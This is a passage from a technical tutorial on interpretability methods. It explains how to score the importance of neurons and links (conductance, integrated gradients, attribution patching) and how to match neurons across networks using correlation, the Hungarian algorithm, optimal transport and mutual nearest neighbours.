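| y = x, F = max(y − 1, 0) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| y₁ = y₂ = x, F = min(y₁ + y₂, 1) | 1 | 1 each | 0 each | 0 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| y = ReLU(2x − 1), F = min(y, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

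With F = min(y, 1), gradient times activation is zero even though the neuron produced the entire output, because the output no longer changes with the neuron's activation at the end of the path. With F = max(y − 1, 0), the same score is 11 times too high, because the first 1.0 of activation had no effect. Both cases are adapted from Dhamdhere and colleagues. Ablation fails for the two redundant neurons. Integrated gradients fail in the last row because the average gradient includes the first half of the path, where the neuron is inactive.

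Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, proved a general version of this difference. Suppose the output is a sum of separate branches, and resetting one branch to its baseline value changes the output more than resetting another. Conductance then always gives the first branch the larger score in absolute value, while integrated gradients may not.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested the scores on Inception, an image classifier, by comparing them with ablation effects on 100 photographs. The correlation was 0.07 for activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They caution that the last figure is inflated, since removing filters one at a time resembles taking a gradient. The average gradient alone, called internal influence, reached 0.49 on Inception and −0.43 on a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. Removing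 filters in order of conductance, highest first, changed Inception's classification after an average of 3.7 filters. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 photographs.

The rescaling example matters most when comparing two networks, because ranking neurons by activation can give two equivalent networks different top-k sets, while conductance, gradient times activation and ablation to zero do not depend on scale. Completeness also helps, because dividing a neuron's conductance by F(x) − F(x′) gives its share of the output change, which an analyst can compare between networks whose outputs have different ranges. These shares become erratic when the total change is close to zero.

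A score that is accurate within one network can also be unreliable for comparing networks. Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT, a faster method that uses hand-designed rules for nonlinearities, on a classifier of handwritten digits. They reset a tenth of the neurons in a convolutional layer to their baseline activations and compared the change in output with the change that the scores predicted. In the second layer, DeepLIFT's average error was 146, compared with 256 for conductance. But DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

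### Scores for links

The magnitude of a weight, |w|, takes the least compute of any score for a link and uses no data. It can rank a link highly even if the earlier neuron is never active on the domain in question. The weight-times-activation score corrects this by multiplying |w| by the typical size of the earlier neuron's activation over the probe inputs. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) adds up these products over a neuron's incoming weights to score the whole neuron. None of these scores measures whether the later neuron affects the output.

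Fisher information measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to a weight:

I(w) = E[(∂ log p(label | x)/∂w)²]

The average is over the probe inputs and over labels drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. Multiplying it by half the squared weight gives the score ½ I(w) w², which estimates how much the predictions would change if the weight were removed. Squaring discards the sign, so the score doesn't distinguish weights that raise an output from weights that lower it. The score also treats each weight separately, so it misses redundancy between weights, and it is close to zero for every weight when the network is very confident.

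Conductance extends to links as well. Let zₖ be the input that neuron k receives before its nonlinearity, and let wⱼₖ be the weight from neuron j. The link's conductance is

Cⱼₖ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂zₖ) wⱼₖ (dyⱼ/dα) dα

In a network without skip connections, a neuron's conductance equals the sum of the conductances of its incoming links, and also the sum of those of its outgoing links. In network A above, for example, neuron 1 has incoming weights of 2 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 5. For the input (3, 2) and a zero baseline, its incoming links have conductances of 30 and −10, which add up to the neuron's conductance of 20.

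In language models, analysts usually score the connections between whole components with edge attribution patching. It approximates activation patching and takes three runs of the model:

1. Run a clean prompt, such as "The book on the table".
2. Run a matching corrupted prompt, such as "The books on the table", and record how each component's output differs between the two.
3. Choose a metric M, here the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs, and run the model backwards to get the gradient of M with respect to each component's input.

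The score of the link from component u to component v is then

(aᵤ(clean) − aᵤ(corrupted)) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

where aᵤ is what u adds to the residual stream. Patching each link separately would take a run per link, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of links in GPT-2 Small, one of the smallest language models still in wide use for such research, at around 10,000. The paper also notes that matched pairs of prompts are much harder to write for natural text than for fill-in-the-blank sentences.

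The incoming link of the single ReLU neuron shows which of these scores stay the same under rescaling. The Fisher information is computed by treating the network's output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, and edge attribution patching uses a corrupted input of 0.

| Score of the incoming link | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2 | 20 |
| Weight × activation | 2 | 20 |
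| Fisher information | 9 | 0.09 |
| Fisher information × squared weight | 36 | 36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 6 | 6 |
| Link conductance | 6 | 6 |

Like gradient times activation, attribution patching extrapolates from a single gradient. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the resulting error for individual components, mostly attention heads, in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects across these combinations. Exact patching ranked one GPT-2 head 7th, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so an analyst who kept the top 20 would have left it out.

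Most of the error came from nonlinear steps later in the network, not from the component itself. Zhang and Wang add a term for the curvature of the metric, which requires one more backward pass. This correction usually helped, and moved the misplaced head up to 12th. But on one model it raised the error from 22 to 47 percent, because the two prompts were too far apart for the correction to be accurate. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18 percent.

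### From single inputs to a top-k set

All of these scores except magnitude are computed on one input at a time, so the analyst has to combine them across inputs. Most studies take the average. A neuron that scores +5 on half of the inputs and −5 on the rest has an average of zero, so the analyst has to decide whether to average signed scores, absolute scores or only positive ones, and use the same choice for both networks.

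An average also doesn't show how much a neuron's contribution varies between inputs. A neuron that scores 1 on every input has the same average as one that scores 100 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty that grows with this variation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) selects the top 10 percent of a model's parts for each input, then keeps the parts selected for at least half of the inputs. In five language models, these recurring parts made up a median of 89 percent of each input's selection when the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, but only 4 percent when they were individual neurons. An average over many inputs may therefore pick out a set of neurons that the network never uses together on any one input.

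Rank aggregation makes the result less dependent on extreme scores. In the Borda method, each input ranks the neurons, and the analyst adds up the ranks. Here are three neurons scored on three inputs:

| Neuron | Scores | Average score | Ranks | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9, 1, 1 | 3.7 | 1, 3, 3 | 7 |
| Q | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 |
| R | 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 3, 2, 2 | 7 |

Averaging ranks P first, while the Borda method ranks Q first and ties P with R. Ranks discard the size of the differences between scores, so the Borda method can undervalue a neuron that is essential for a few inputs. Eswar and colleagues use the same procedure to combine two different scores instead of scores from different inputs.

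Small choices of this kind can change the result a great deal. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, looked for the links that a Llama model with a billion weights uses to name a year later than a given one. The selected links had a Jaccard overlap of 0.57 with a reference set when scores were summed and 0.09 when the median was used, though the sets were small, at 10 to 28 links. In language models, each neuron has a score at every token, so these scores must also be combined. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the maximum over tokens to find neurons involved in cultural knowledge. With the mean instead, masking the selected neurons barely affected the model's benchmark results.

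In a classifier, neurons can be selected for each class separately or for all classes together. Suppose a neuron scores 10 on bicycles and 0 on the other 30 categories of Office-31. Its overall average is 0.32, so it ranks below a neuron that scores 0.5 on everything. An overall ranking therefore favours general-purpose neurons, and it changes if one domain contains more bicycle images. Dhamdhere and colleagues averaged within each class and kept the filters with the highest value for any class. To check the selection, they trained simple classifiers on these filters alone to tell five classes apart. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69 percent when they chose by conductance and 47 percent when they chose by activation.

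The analyst also has to decide whether to rank all layers together. Wang and colleagues took a fixed number of neurons from each layer because their scores were concentrated in late layers, so a single ranking would have consisted mostly of late neurons. In a network without skip connections, conductance scores add up to the same total in every layer, so neurons in narrow layers tend to score higher.

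Finally, the scores don't determine how large k should be. Wang and colleagues selected MLP neurons separately for mathematics, code and general text in one language model. The overlap of the three sets was 0.085 for the top 1 percent of each layer, 0.110 for the top 5 percent and 0.137 for the top 10 percent. Larger sets also overlap more by chance. Reporting results for several values of k shows whether a conclusion depends on the cut-off.

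### Which inputs to score on

The low overlap between mathematics, code and general text came from a single network with fixed weights. Only the inputs differed. Attention channels, meaning the separate numbers that the heads output, overlapped more, at 0.264 for the top 1 percent, but most of those were still not shared by all three. Importance is thus a property of a neuron together with a set of inputs, and an analyst with two networks and two domains can ask three different questions:

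| Source network scored on | Target network scored on | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Source data | Does the target network still handle the source domain with the same parts? |
| Target data | Target data | Do the two networks handle the target domain with the same parts? |
| Source data | Target data | Does each network rely on the same parts for its own domain? |

Scoring both networks on source data is the natural choice for studying forgetting. Scoring both on target data suits studying what adaptation changed, but the source network may perform poorly on that domain, as the Office-31 classifier did on webcam pictures. Its top predicted label would then often be wrong, so scores for that label would show how the network reaches an error, and scores for the correct label would be about a label the network did not predict.

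Scoring each network on its own domain is closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether two domains share neurons. It is also the hardest to interpret, because different inputs alone can lower the overlap. The analyst can estimate this effect by scoring the source network on both domains. Suppose that network's top-k sets for shop photographs and webcam pictures have an overlap of 0.4. If scoring the source network on shop photographs and the target network on webcam pictures also gives an overlap of 0.4, the difference in inputs alone may explain it.

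Differences within a domain can matter as much. Wu and colleagues scored the links of GPT-2 Small on sentences that all test subject-verb agreement. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and the important links for one group had almost no overlap with those for the other. If the source and target data happened to contain different sentence patterns, an analyst could mistake the resulting difference in important links for a difference between domains.

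A neuron can score high on a domain without being specific to it. Wang and colleagues scored neurons of the language model Qwen3-4B on Python problems and then switched off the top five MLP neurons in each layer. When they chose the neurons by gradient times activation, accuracy fell from 82 to 10 percent on the Python problems and from 81 to 15 percent on a test of general knowledge, so these neurons matter for almost everything the model does. To find more specific neurons, Wang and colleagues also scored neurons on ordinary text and dropped those that ranked high there.

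### Agreement between scores and stability across samples

Eswar and colleagues compared importance scores by using each one to rank the rows of the weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Each row produces one output number. Mean activation and weight times activation gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.88. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had a correlation of 0.65. LRP passes the output backwards and divides it among the neurons that contributed. Rows that ranked high by mean activation or weight times activation tended to rank low by integrated gradients and LRP, with negative correlations down to −0.58.

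To check which rankings were right, they removed the 30 percent of rows with the lowest scores and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The intact model had a perplexity of 10.6. The table also shows how stable each score is, measured as the overlap between the rows ranked lowest using 8 text samples and those ranked lowest using 128.

| Score | Overlap, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after removal |
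|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| Weight × activation | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 | 98 |
| LRP and integrated gradients, ranks combined | 0.73 | 66 |

The most stable scores did the most damage, so choosing a score by reproducibility alone would have meant choosing the worst one here. Weight times activation barely depends on the sample because the weights dominate it, so its stability is weak evidence that it finds the right rows.

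Part of the difference comes from how many rows each method removes from each layer. When Eswar and colleagues removed random rows but took as many from each layer as LRP had, perplexity was 459, lower than with LRP's own choice. LRP's success at finding dispensable rows in this model therefore came from choosing the right layers. The same control for integrated gradients gave 1,301, against 98 for the real selection, so integrated gradients did identify the right rows within layers. When two networks' top-k sets overlap, a similar control is worth running to check whether the sets share particular neurons or are only concentrated in the same layers.

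Even two gradient-based scores can disagree strongly. Li and Subramani compared integrated gradients, as used in edge attribution patching, with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with an LRP signal. The correlation between the two scores over attention heads and MLPs averaged 0.36. The sets they selected for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while the sets that integrated gradients selected for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the score made more difference than changing the task. If one study lists the important parts of a source network and another lists those of a target network, the lists can be compared only if both studies used the same score.

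Scoring methods seem to agree more on the parts that matter most. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) looked at the GPT-2 attention heads that earlier research had identified as helping to work out who received something in a sentence. Most methods ranked these heads similarly. One exception was a head in layer 9, which some methods scored highly but integrated gradients and even direct interventions ranked among the lowest.

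The choice of inputs adds further variation. In GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of patching each link on many inputs. A link's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average, and with edge attribution patching the variation often exceeded the average. They also resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and selected the important links from each sample. Over three models and three tasks, the mean overlap between two selections was 0.56. Wu and colleagues ran similar tests with separate subsets of 1,000 prompts and found that conductance gave overlaps at least as high as integrated gradients did.

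An overlap of 0.56 between two networks could thus be no different from the overlap between two samples from one network. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a set of links stable only if its mean overlap under resampling is above 0.8. An analyst can run this test on each network separately before comparing them, which requires repeating the selection but no further training.

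## Matching the neurons of one network to those of another

After listing the important neurons in each network, an analyst matches them across networks. In independently trained networks, neurons with the same index don't generally correspond, so most methods measure the similarity between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other, then use a rule to choose pairs based on those scores. Whether two important neurons count as shared can depend on the rule used.

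### The similarity matrix

The usual way to measure similarity is to run the same probe inputs through both networks and record every neuron's activations. Two neurons are similar if their activations rise and fall on the same inputs. The correlation between neuron i of the source network and neuron j of the target network is

rᵢⱼ = Σₜ (xᵢ(t) − x̄ᵢ)(yⱼ(t) − ȳⱼ) / (n σᵢ σⱼ)

Here xᵢ(t) and yⱼ(t) are the two activations on input t, x̄ᵢ and ȳⱼ are their averages over the n inputs, and σᵢ and σⱼ are their standard deviations. The correlation lies between −1 and 1. The similarity matrix has a row for each source neuron and a column for each target neuron, so two layers with 96 channels each give 9,216 correlations.

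In a convolutional network, every position in the image can count as a separate observation. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) did this for classifiers whose first layer has 55 by 55 positions, which gives 3,025 observations per image. Two channels then correlate highly only if they are active in the same places, not just on the same images. If the two networks' grids of positions differ in size, an analyst can resample the smaller one to match the larger, as *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) does to compare vision models of different designs.

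Language models often split the same text into different tokens. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, keep only the token boundaries that both models share. If one model splits "webcam pictures" into "web", "cam", " picture" and "s", and the other splits it into "webcam", " pict" and "ures", the shared pieces are "webcam" and " pictures". They then average each neuron's activation over the tokens in each piece.

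Correlation ignores both the scale of a neuron's activations and their average level. Uncentred cosine similarity ignores only the scale, because it doesn't subtract the averages:

cosᵢⱼ = Σₜ xᵢ(t) yⱼ(t) / √(Σₜ xᵢ(t)² · Σₜ yⱼ(t)²)

The difference between cosine similarity and correlation matters for neurons that are always active. Suppose one neuron has activations of 5, 6, 5 and 6 on four inputs and another has 6, 5, 6 and 5. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but their correlation is −1. Cosine similarity can pair neurons just because both have high average activations.

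Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, used an even simpler measure, the sum of the products xᵢ(t)yⱼ(t) with no centring or scaling. They reordered one network's neurons to bring its activations as close as possible to the other's. Reordering doesn't change the sum of the squared activations, so minimising the squared differences is the same as maximising these products. Correlation worked equally well in their experiments, and it is safer for comparing networks from different domains, whose activations may differ in scale and average level.

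The correlation between two neurons depends on the probe inputs. A detector of dark objects and a detector of outlines may be hard to tell apart on product photographs with white backgrounds, but they are easy to tell apart on cluttered webcam pictures. If a neuron is inactive on every probe input, its standard deviation is zero, so its correlation with any other neuron is undefined. In gated MLPs, where the sign of a neuron's activation is arbitrary, a correlation of −0.9 is as good a match as 0.9.

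### What to compare besides activations

An analyst can also correlate importance scores, using a neuron's conductance on each probe input in place of its activation. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of comparison alongside activation patterns and example images. Importance scores can distinguish two neurons that respond to the same inputs but have opposite effects on the output.

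Matching on importance pairs neurons that their networks use similarly, whereas matching on activations pairs neurons that respond similarly. Suppose both networks have a wheel detector, but only the source network relies on it to recognise bicycles. Activation matching pairs the two detectors, and their importance scores then show that the target network uses its detector less. Importance matching may not pair them at all, so it can look as if the target network has no wheel detector. It also favours pairs with similar scores, which biases any later test of whether matched neurons are equally important. Finally, it requires the two networks to have comparable outputs.

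A third option is to compare neurons by their weights, which requires no probe inputs. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) instead gives each neuron a signature based on a sample of its activation region, the set of inputs on which it is active, and builds the table of costs from these signatures. Rescaling a ReLU neuron by a positive number changes its weights but not its activation region.

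### Nearest neighbours and mutual nearest neighbours

Here is a similarity matrix for two layers with three neurons each:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Source 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Source 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The nearest-neighbour rule, also called semi-matching, takes the highest number in each row. It pairs source 1 and source 2 with target 1, and source 3 with target 2, leaving target 3 unmatched. The average correlation of these pairs is 0.67. Starting from the target neurons and taking the highest number in each column gives different pairs, with an average of 0.63.

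This asymmetry is worse when the layers differ in width. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example with two unrelated networks of three neurons each and a third network of six neurons. Every neuron in the small networks has a perfect counterpart in the large one, so each small network gets a nearest-neighbour score of 1 with the large network and 0 with the other small one. A wide layer tends to score as similar to any other layer because it contains more candidate matches for each of that layer's neurons.

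Choosing the highest of many correlations also makes a match look better than it is, since some correlations are high by chance. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) addresses this by choosing matches on one set of inputs and measuring their correlations on another.

Mutual matching is stricter because it keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's nearest neighbour. In the example, that leaves only source 1 and target 1. Source 2's nearest neighbour is also target 1, but target 1 is closer to source 1 than to source 2. Target 2's nearest neighbour is source 1, but source 1 is closer to target 1.

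A looser version of the rule pairs two neurons if each is among the other's k nearest. With k = 2, sources 1 and 2 in the example each pair with both targets 1 and 2, for a total of four mutual pairs. (This k is unrelated to the size of a top-k set.) Mutual matching has no minimum correlation, so two neurons with a correlation of only 0.2 form a pair if neither has a better partner. An analyst may want to add a cut-off.

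### One-to-one assignment

One-to-one assignment pairs every source neuron with a different target neuron so that the total correlation is as high as possible. Repeatedly taking the most correlated remaining pair doesn't guarantee this. In the example, it would first pair source 1 with target 1 at 0.90, leaving pairs with correlations of 0.30 and 0.15, for a total of 1.35.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the complete assignment with the smallest total of 1 − r, without trying every order. Subtracting the same number from every entry in a row or column of the table of 1 − r values lowers the total of every complete assignment by that number, so the best assignment stays the same.

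1. Subtract the smallest cost in each row from that row, then the smallest in each column from that column. The rows become (0, 0.10, 0.70), (0, 0.55, 0.55) and (0.05, 0, 0).
2. Look for a zero in every row with no two in the same column. Sources 1 and 2 both have their only zero in column 1, so there is no such set yet.
3. Cover all the zeros with as few lines as possible, here column 1 and row 3. Subtract the smallest uncovered number, 0.10, from every uncovered entry, and add it where two lines cross. The rows become (0, 0, 0.60), (0, 0.45, 0.45) and (0.15, 0, 0).
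4. Look again. Source 1 can now take target 2, source 2 can take target 1, and source 3 can take target 3.

The total correlation is 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.15 = 1.80. No other assignment has a higher total, but source 3 is matched to a nearly unrelated neuron because no other is left. The assignment also leaves out the strongest pair in the matrix, source 1 and target 1. If those two are the most important neurons of their networks, the Jaccard overlap of the two top-1 sets is 1 under mutual matching and 0 under one-to-one assignment. Reporting the correlation of each matched pair makes such cases visible.

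### Soft matching

One-to-one assignment leaves some neurons unmatched when the layers have different widths. Khosla and Williams solve this with optimal transport, which can match one neuron to several others. The method divides a fixed amount of mass equally among the source neurons, then moves it so that each target neuron also receives an equal share. A source neuron may split its mass among several targets. The method chooses the split that minimizes the total dissimilarity between matched neurons, weighted by the mass moved between them.

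For Nₓ source neurons and N_y target neurons, the score is

s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

where every Pᵢⱼ is at least zero, each row of P adds up to 1/Nₓ, and each column adds up to 1/N_y. Pᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from source neuron i to target neuron j. With target 3 removed from the example, the best plan is:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Source 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
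| Source 3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Source 1 divides its share equally between the two targets, and the score is 0.65. This score would be the same if source and target were swapped, whereas the nearest-neighbour score is 0.67 in one direction and 0.85 in the other.

When the layers have the same width, the best plan doesn't need to split anything and soft matching reduces to one-to-one assignment. For the full matrix, the score is 1.80/3 = 0.60. There is also a distance version:

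d² = min over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

If each neuron's list of activations has mean 0 and length 1, then ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² = 2 − 2rᵢⱼ, so the same plan solves both problems and d² = 2 − 2s. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) computes the plan with a standard method called the network simplex algorithm.

Soft matching still has to match every neuron, including source 3. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance For Neural Representational Comparison With Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) drops this requirement, and in its simulations the method kept correct matches when outliers were added. In the three-by-three example, leaving a third of each network unmatched would exclude source 3 and target 3 and raise the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.83. The analyst has to choose how much to leave unmatched. This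 version suits networks from different domains, where some neurons probably have no counterpart.

All these rules work within a pair of layers or across whole networks. If the networks differ in depth, it may be unclear which layers to compare. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) runs soft matching on every pair of layers, then uses how closely each pair matches to work out which layers correspond.

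### Common and rare features

Li and colleagues used nearest-neighbour matching and one-to-one assignment to test whether networks trained from different random starts learn the same features. They trained four networks on ImageNet, all based on AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 percent.

In the first layer, nearest-neighbour correlations between two of the networks ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Both networks had some features in common, but other features were rare and had no close single-neuron counterpart. On average, matches were best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. When Li and colleagues repeated the one-to-one assignment with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

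For most first-layer neurons, nearest-neighbour matching and one-to-one assignment gave the same partner. Where the partners differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same features. If one network has six filters for human faces and the other has five, one-to-one assignment pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron. An unmatched neuron is therefore weak evidence that the other network lacks the feature, because that network may spread it over several neurons.

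All four networks learned from the same images, so their rare features came from differences between training runs. Two networks trained on different domains will also have unmatched neurons because of such differences, even if the change of domain has no effect.

### Matching by weights

Ainsworth and colleagues developed a method that matches neurons by their weights alone. It pairs neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights point in similar directions. Networks A and B from the permutation example have the same two neurons in opposite orders. Multiplying the corresponding weights of each pair of neurons and adding up the products gives:

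| | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, neuron 1 | −10 | 30 |
| A, neuron 2 | 11 | −10 |

The best assignment pairs A's neuron 1 with B's neuron 2 and A's neuron 2 with B's neuron 1, for a total of 41. Pairing the neurons in their stored order would give −20.

Deeper networks are harder, because the order of one layer affects the comparison of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best matching is NP-hard once there are two or more hidden layers, so no fast method is likely to solve it in every case. Their algorithm looks for a good solution one layer at a time:

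1. Start with the neurons in their stored order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed.
3. Score every pair of neurons in that layer by their incoming and outgoing weights, and solve the one-to-one assignment.
4. Reorder the layer, move on to another, and repeat until no order changes.

Weight matching usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. Blends of the two networks performed about as well with weight matching as with activation matching. A third method, which learned the order of the neurons by training on the data, did best but needed far more computation. Ainsworth and colleagues also merged networks trained on separate datasets. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy.

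Weight matching doesn't require probe inputs, but it counts all of a neuron's connections equally, including any the domain never uses. Rescaling a neuron also changes its similarity scores. A more serious problem is that weight matching biases later comparisons of links. It pairs neurons to make the two networks' weights agree as much as possible, so some of the agreement between links comes from the matching itself. Pairs chosen by activation have less of this bias.

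### Aligning networks trained on different periods

When more than two networks are matched in pairs, the matches can be inconsistent. Neuron 5 in the first network may match neuron 8 in the second, which matches neuron 3 in the third, but matching the first network directly to the third may pair neuron 5 with neuron 9. Crisostomi studies methods that match many networks jointly. A simple alternative is to align every network to a common average, or centroid.

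Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, did this with classifiers trained on different periods of the same data stream. Guan divided a stream of Reddit posts, labelled by whether and how they mislead, into 35 windows of 60 days, and a stream of Yelp reviews, labelled by star rating, into 56 windows of 90 days. Guan then trained ten networks with different random seeds on each window, 910 in all. Each network had one hidden layer and took its inputs from larger, frozen models.

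Within each window, Guan described every hidden neuron by its incoming and outgoing weights and averaged these descriptions over the ten networks. Guan then used the Hungarian algorithm to match each network's neurons to the averaged ones, recomputed the average from the reordered networks, and repeated both steps until the result stopped changing.

Before alignment, the networks' weights clustered by random seed. After alignment, they clustered by time window, and the windows formed a continuous path. This path suggests that the neurons are in largely the same order across windows, perhaps because networks with the same seed started from similar weights in every window. The clusters alone don't show this, since Guan aligned the networks within each window and describes no separate step for aligning the averages.

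Guan used the path to divide each timeline into phases, 11 for Reddit and 15 for Yelp. Classifiers worked better on other windows from their own phase, but dividing the timeline into equal parts gave nearly the same advantage. On Reddit, the distance between two phases' aligned weights correlated at −0.62 with how well classifiers transferred between them. A simple comparison of label frequencies correlated more strongly, at −0.88. Guan notes that the alignment didn't remove rescaling, which may have inflated the weight distances.

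### Rosetta Neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* used mutual matching to look for neurons that recur across very different vision models. The models included classifiers, image generators and a model trained on captioned pictures. Some of the generators were trained only on photographs of cats or horses. Comparing the models on 1,600 generated images, with k = 5, typically revealed about 50 shared concepts, such as contours, colours and parts of objects.

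Dravid and colleagues extended the method to language models and asked how the number of matches grows with model size. Their models came from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) and had between about 100 million and 30 billion weights. For each comparison, they picked models of similar size from different families and ran about 10 million tokens of text through them. They then correlated every MLP neuron in one model with every MLP neuron in the other, regardless of layer, and kept only the pairs in which each neuron was the other's most correlated neuron (mutual nearest neighbours with k = 1).

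The number of matches R followed a power law in the number of neurons N:

R = c·N^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, and the curves fitted closely (R² around 0.99). A separate comparison of image generators with other vision models gave exponents in the same range. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many matches, but the proportion of its neurons that match is almost 80 percent lower. Proportions of shared neurons are therefore hard to compare between studies that used models of different sizes.

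Two controls show that the growth doesn't come from the matching rule. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number didn't rise steadily with size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the input positions of one trained model, each neuron kept its activations, but they no longer lined up with the other model's, and only about 20 to 100 matches remained. Raising k increased the number of matches but left the exponent in a similar range. The trend also held for neurons shared by three families.

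#### Why the number grows slowly

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model in which features compete for neurons. The r-th most important feature has importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Its isolation s_r is the ratio between the variation it causes in its best neuron and the variation from everything else there. Training is assumed to maximise

Σᵣ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σᵣ s_r ≤ κN

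where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings diminishing returns. At the best allocation, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that has any, so r^(−β)/(1 + s_r) is constant. This gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to rank r₀, and zero after that. The isolation scores add up to an amount that grows like r₀^β. That amount can't exceed κN, so r₀ grows like N^(1/β), and so does the number of features above any fixed level of isolation.

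Isolated features are also the ones that matching can find. If a feature has isolation s in both networks and the rest of the two neurons' activity is unrelated, the correlation between the neurons is s/(1 + s), which is 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.9 for s = 9. The remaining features share neurons with others, and each network mixes them differently.

The measured exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. This is a weak test of the model, since every exponent below 1 corresponds to some value of β. The model also predicts that matched neurons become more selective in larger networks while the rest stay mixed. Dravid and colleagues found this in both language and vision models, though they had to measure selectivity indirectly. For one family of vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron showed a single feature.

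#### The JavaScript neuron

In larger Pythia models, a larger share of the matched neurons' strongest activations occurred on code and mathematics. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of text, so more exposure to these subjects can't explain the shift. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons showed no comparable trend.

To see how specific a matched neuron can be, Dravid and colleagues picked one from Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. They used its average activation to select functions from a collection of code in six programming languages, in which JavaScript makes up about 6 percent of the tokens. They then trained a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights on the selected functions and tested it on other JavaScript code. For comparison, they used three other selections of the same size: one made with an unmatched JavaScript neuron from the same layer, one made at random,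 and the true JavaScript subset. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a selection contains most of the JavaScript functions and little else.

| Selection | F1 | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True JavaScript subset | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The matched neuron responded to nearly all the JavaScript, even though the researchers had chosen it using different text. The unmatched neuron also responded to PHP and other web code. This compares only two neurons, each the strongest candidate of its kind, so it doesn't show how specific matched neurons usually are.

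Dravid and colleagues caution that matched neurons are only part of what networks share, because attention heads, circuits and groups of neurons can also correspond. The language models all learned from broad collections of text, so the results are weak evidence of how many neurons two networks would share if each were trained on a different narrow domain.

### Matching by concept label

An analyst can also give each neuron a label, such as "dog" or "wheel", and compare the labels instead of pairing neurons directly. This works for layers of any width, and the result is easy to read. *CAN* (Li, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) used this method on two ResNet-50 classifiers trained on different parts of ImageNet. One learned 550 classes of artificial things, such as tools, furniture and cooked food, and the other learned 450 classes of natural things, such as animals and plants.

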